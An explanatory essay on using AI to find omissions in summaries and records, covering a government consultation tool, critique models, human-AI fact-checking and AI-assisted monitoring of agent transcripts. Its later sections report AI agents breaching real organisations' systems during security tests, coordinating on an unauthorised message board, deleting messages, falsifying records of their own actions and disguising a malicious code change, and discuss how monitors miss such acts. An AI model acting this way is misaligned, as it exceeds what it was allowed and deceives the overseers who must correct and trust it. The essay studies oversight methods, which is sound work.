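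The first live test of the government's Humphrey AI tool was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, with six open questions and about 2,000 responses. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reports that Scottish officials also reviewed every response themselves. They and the tool agreed "the majority of the time", and the differences had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. The government's announcement, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, calls the results after expert review "nearly identical".

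That is good evidence about the most common themes, but a ranking can stay the same even if the tool misses many mentions. Suppose three themes appear in 800, 400 and 200 responses and the tool finds three-quarters of each. It would report 600, 300 and 150, which is the correct order, but miss 350 mentions. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, a summary of the official report, gives an F1 of 0.76 for the matching. That score could mean 76% precision and 76% recall, or 91% precision and only 65% recall.

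The government later used Consult for a larger consultation with tens of thousands of responses. According to *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool's results matched those of at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups' results matched each other 55% of the time.

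Those percentages aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to agree with either of two groups than with one in particular. A third group of people who agreed with each of the others 55% of the time could agree with at least one of them up to 78% of the time. The tool did slightly better than that. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, it must have matched each group at least 60% of the time on average. The low agreement between the experts also suggests that there was no single correct answer.

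None of these figures shows whether the tool lost an unusual point. Suppose one nurse explains that a draft rule would accidentally ban a routine treatment. The tool might accurately match her response to a theme called "concerns about regulation", but officials who read only the themes would never learn about the mistake. Her point could matter more than the most common theme, even though no one else made it.

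The experts' check couldn't reliably catch this either. In 22 hours, they would have had about four seconds for each of the 20,000 responses, so they can't have read them all. The team reviewed stakeholders' responses in detail by hand, which would catch an unusual point made by a stakeholder but not necessarily one made by a member of the public. To look for omissions, an official could read a random sample of the other responses without seeing the themes, write down the points that might change the policy, and check whether the summary includes them.

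## Using AI to help people find omissions

An official who wanted to be sure that a summary of 20,000 responses had lost nothing important would have to read all of them. But if somebody pointed to the nurse's response, the official could read it in a minute and see that the summary didn't mention the treatment. Checking a possible omission is usually much faster than finding one, so AI can help if it searches for omissions and people check what it finds.

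Suppose a one-page summary of a 60-page contract leaves out a penalty clause on page 47. A lawyer who reads a page in two minutes needs two hours to check the summary against the whole contract. If a program reports that the clause is missing and gives the page number, the lawyer can check the report in about two minutes. Ten such reports take about 20 minutes to check, even if some are wrong. Checking more than 60 would take longer than reading the contract.

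The program saves the lawyer time only on omissions it identifies. If it reports that nothing is missing, the lawyer still needs two hours to confirm that.

### Critique models

A critique model is a language model that points out flaws in a piece of work so that a person can judge them. In an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on criticisms that people had written of summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it didn't mention that the setting was a video game.

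The researchers then asked paid labellers to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt or edit. The model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, either honestly or with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot.

Labellers who saw a model's criticisms of summaries found about 50% more flaws than labellers who didn't. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries the model had written itself, compared with 54% for labellers without the criticisms. Most of the criticisms concerned missing information, and most of the extra flaws were minor.

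The misleading summaries are the best test, because their writers had recorded the deliberate flaws in advance. Labellers found these flaws 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without. The samples were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 percentage points. Help didn't make people much more likely to accept bad criticisms, since the writers judged 71% of the flaws listed with help to be valid, compared with 73% without.

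Saunders and colleagues also found that the model could detect more flaws than it could explain. They had it choose the better of two summaries, using either its estimate of whether each had a flaw or the seriousness of a flaw it had named. The estimates led to better choices, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. An assistant that shows people only the flaws it can describe may therefore leave out some that it detects. Showing a low score without a reason could still help people decide which summaries to read closely.

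These models are now very old, and people needed only about ten minutes to assess each summary, which left little room for AI to help. The researchers also warn that checking work isn't always easier than doing it. For instance, a criticism that depends on an economic forecast may be as hard to judge as the answer it criticises.

### Better detection and more false alarms

Later studies suggest that models are better critics when given a specific task. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, cites work from 2023 in which models were poor at finding flaws when reviewing a whole paper but did better when told to look for errors. The fact-list method for medical notes similarly improved results by using questions about one fact at a time.

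Some AI reviewers now find more of the critical flaws in scientific papers than human reviewers do, according to *PRISM* (2026). But they also invent flaws. These were all minor, and made up about 3.6% of the flaws that one system reported and about 16.2% for another.

False alarms can do more damage than those percentages suggest. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how plausible but wrong AI reports overwhelm software maintainers and make them doubt the real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested models that review the code for computer chips, found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. Having the model give its reasoning before its verdict improved results the most. It also found that testing with artificial bugs made the models look better than they were, because it hid the kinds of bug they missed.

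Models used as judges have been much worse at finding omissions than errors in the text, so high detection rates for papers and code don't show that the same models would notice a missing allergy in a medical note.

### Combining human and AI ratings

People and software can also divide the checking between them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI rater searched the web and judged 50 times whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers treated the share of judgements that agreed as the rater's confidence, and used human ratings instead when that share was 62% or less.

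| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people for the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence for the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate where it was unsure, so the combination did better than either. The last row probably overstates the value of the evidence, because those raters worked later than the unassisted ones and some may already have had practice. When different groups did the task at the same time, seeing the evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 from 69.3% to 73.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences.

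Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person checked. The figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, 111 in the 280 sentences that people rated and 125 in the 1,638 that it rated confidently. People with the evidence cut the 111 to about 43, so the 125 unchecked errors made up about three-quarters of the final total.

Raters' accuracy also depended on what the assistant showed them. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were more accurate than unassisted raters when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. Those who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages were also more accurate when the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help), and were no less accurate when it was wrong.

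The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, experienced raters did no better with the evidence than without it, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that tests an assistant on new staff would need to test it again once those staff have experience.

Jain and colleagues studied false statements, so their results may not fully apply to omissions. The results still suggest that an assistant should show a reviewer the passage that seems to be missing and let the reviewer decide whether it matters.

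### AI that chooses which records people read

When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, the AI company keeps a transcript of the model's actions and often its reasoning. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so models help choose which ones people see.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one such search. The company had found three cases in which one of its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during a security test. That review covered 141,006 test runs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). After finding a fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those,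 and the search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. One of the four happened in January but wasn't discovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of them. They weren't a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it widened the search. An incident with none of the signs the first scan looked for would still be among the other 472 million transcripts.

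METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives a more detailed account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, after coordinating on an unauthorised message board. The report explains how three investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts in six days at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens.

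The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading:

1. They chose 12 behaviours to look for, such as deceiving people or deleting messages, and ran a separate search of all the transcripts for each.
2. For every section of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked up the context in some of the transcripts, and wrote a report.
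4. The investigators read parts of these reports and checked selected passages themselves.

The random selection in the third step seems to have come from entries the model had already listed, so it could expose wrong ratings but not behaviour the model had failed to list. The investigators did read some randomly chosen passages of the transcripts, but they don't report an error rate.

### How METR checked for missing records

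The investigators tested more carefully whether OpenAI had given them the right transcripts. They initially had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the transcript in which each was written. The agent could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack.

OpenAI searched again and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It gave the investigators a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and found a likely author for six more.

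The test could detect missing transcripts because the messages came from a separate record. Anyone can confirm a match by comparing the message with the transcript, but the agent's failure to find a match was only weak evidence that a transcript was missing, since a second search doubled the number of matches.

A model can miss relevant material even when it searches the right transcripts. A search for agents that had falsified records of their own actions found 96 cases but missed several others, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. An earlier, more general search for deception hadn't picked up this kind of falsification. The investigators discovered it through follow-up work and then wrote a search for it.

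The model also made mistakes in what it reported. One AI agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to software. The AI agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output of several searches.

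METR is open about these problems and says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could redact confidential information. The account is good evidence that models can help people find important events in a huge collection, but it can't show how many events they missed.

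### The regress objection

Using AI to check AI invites the objection that somebody then has to check the checker. The argument has three premises.

Any assistant that helps people find omissions, whether AI or human, is also a filter. It shows them some possible omissions but not the rest of the material, so it can leave things out too.

An AI used to find omissions may have the same blind spots as the system it is checking. METR's investigators faced this problem because the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They say they can't rule out that the model misled them, although they saw no specific case of it lying. Even an honest model may not report that a fact is missing from a summary if a similar model left it out because it seemed unimportant.

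The match is rarely complete, though. In the 2022 study, the same model wrote and criticised some of the summaries, and people still found more flaws with its help.

The last premise is that people may stop looking where the assistant reports nothing, as automation bias would predict. The 2022 study offers slight evidence of this. Assisted people adopted about as many of the model's criticisms as unassisted people found on their own, but found only about half that number themselves. They may have looked less hard, or they may have clicked on criticisms they would otherwise have written.

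Whether an AI assistant helps depends largely on whether the reviewer keeps searching as carefully as they would without it. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 50% of omissions and an assistant finds 40%. If the reviewer searches just as carefully with the assistant and their misses are independent, they find 70% together. If the reviewer only checks what the assistant reports, they find at most 40%, which is less than the reviewer would find alone. To get back to 50%, the reviewer has to find at least one in six of the omissions that the assistant missed.

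If all three premises hold, a second assistant that checks the first has the same weaknesses. Assistants can still be useful, because an omission that a person has confirmed is real no matter what led the person to look at it. The objection is much stronger against treating an assistant's failure to report omissions as evidence that nothing is missing.

### Reading a random sample without help

People can check an AI assistant for omissions without relying on another model by reading a random sample of the material it didn't flag. Suppose an assistant reviews 10,000 transcripts and flags 400, and people confirm a serious problem in 120 of those. They then read 300 of the other 9,600 at random, without AI help, and find serious problems in three. That suggests the assistant missed about 96 transcripts with serious problems and found 56% of the total (its recall). The 95% confidence interval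 for recall is wide, from about 30% to 86%, but the estimate doesn't depend on trusting the assistant.

An estimate of missed cases from a random sample depends on how many its readers catch. In the 2022 study, unassisted people found only 27% of the deliberate flaws. If readers of the random sample caught the same share of missed cases, the true number would be nearly four times their estimate. They could record their own findings first and then look at the assistant's findings for the same sample. This would reveal some of what they missed without letting the assistant choose what they read.

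Very rare events are harder to find. If Anthropic's first scan had missed 100 serious incidents among the 472 million unflagged transcripts, reviewers would need a random sample of about 14 million transcripts, too many for people to read without AI, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those incidents.

People also have to read long transcripts in extracts. METR's investigators found messages and passages hard to interpret without a lot of context, so an unaided reader might see the important line without realising that it matters.

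### Using assistants with different weaknesses

A second AI assistant helps most if it misses different things from the first. Agarwal reports that a reviewer from a different model family can catch mistakes that reviewers from the same family share, and *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different models over running one model repeatedly. Asking the same model a different question can also help. METR used one model for two searches, and the search for deleted messages revealed a way of communicating that the search for hidden communication had missed.

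Every available model may miss some of the same omissions. If every model misses the same 20%, and each assistant independently catches 75% of the rest, one assistant finds 60% of all omissions, two find 75% and three find 79%. Adding more assistants can't raise the total above 80%. Using different companies' models doesn't guarantee independent errors, since models from more than one family were poor at noticing omissions in medical notes.

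It matters whether the second assistant adds findings or removes them. Agarwal's reviewers try to disprove each reported defect, and only those that survive go forward. This reduces false alarms, but each round is another filter that can remove genuine reports. Agarwal judges the method by the reports that software maintainers and standards bodies accepted, including reports of four security vulnerabilities. Those acceptances are good evidence that many of the surviving reports were real, but they don't measure how many real defects the reviewers rejected.

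### Making claims that people can check

Reviewers don't have to trust an AI assistant as much if it gives a source for every claim. If it reports that a summary omits the penalty clause on page 47, the reviewer can turn to page 47 and check. The assistant may still miss some omissions, but the reviewer can reject any that it reports falsely.

The check has to include enough of the source, because an accurate quotation can still mislead. METR found this when a model's account of the malicious software change left out why the change mattered. The reviewer also has to judge whether the missing item is material, which may take longer than confirming that it is missing.

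When an assistant reports that nothing is missing, the reviewer has no specific page to check. The fact-list method makes the report partly checkable by showing which facts the assistant looked for. The reviewer could choose a few passages of the source at random, write down the important facts in each before seeing the list, and then compare. If an important fact isn't on the list, the assistant didn't check for it, and its report that nothing is missing is unreliable.
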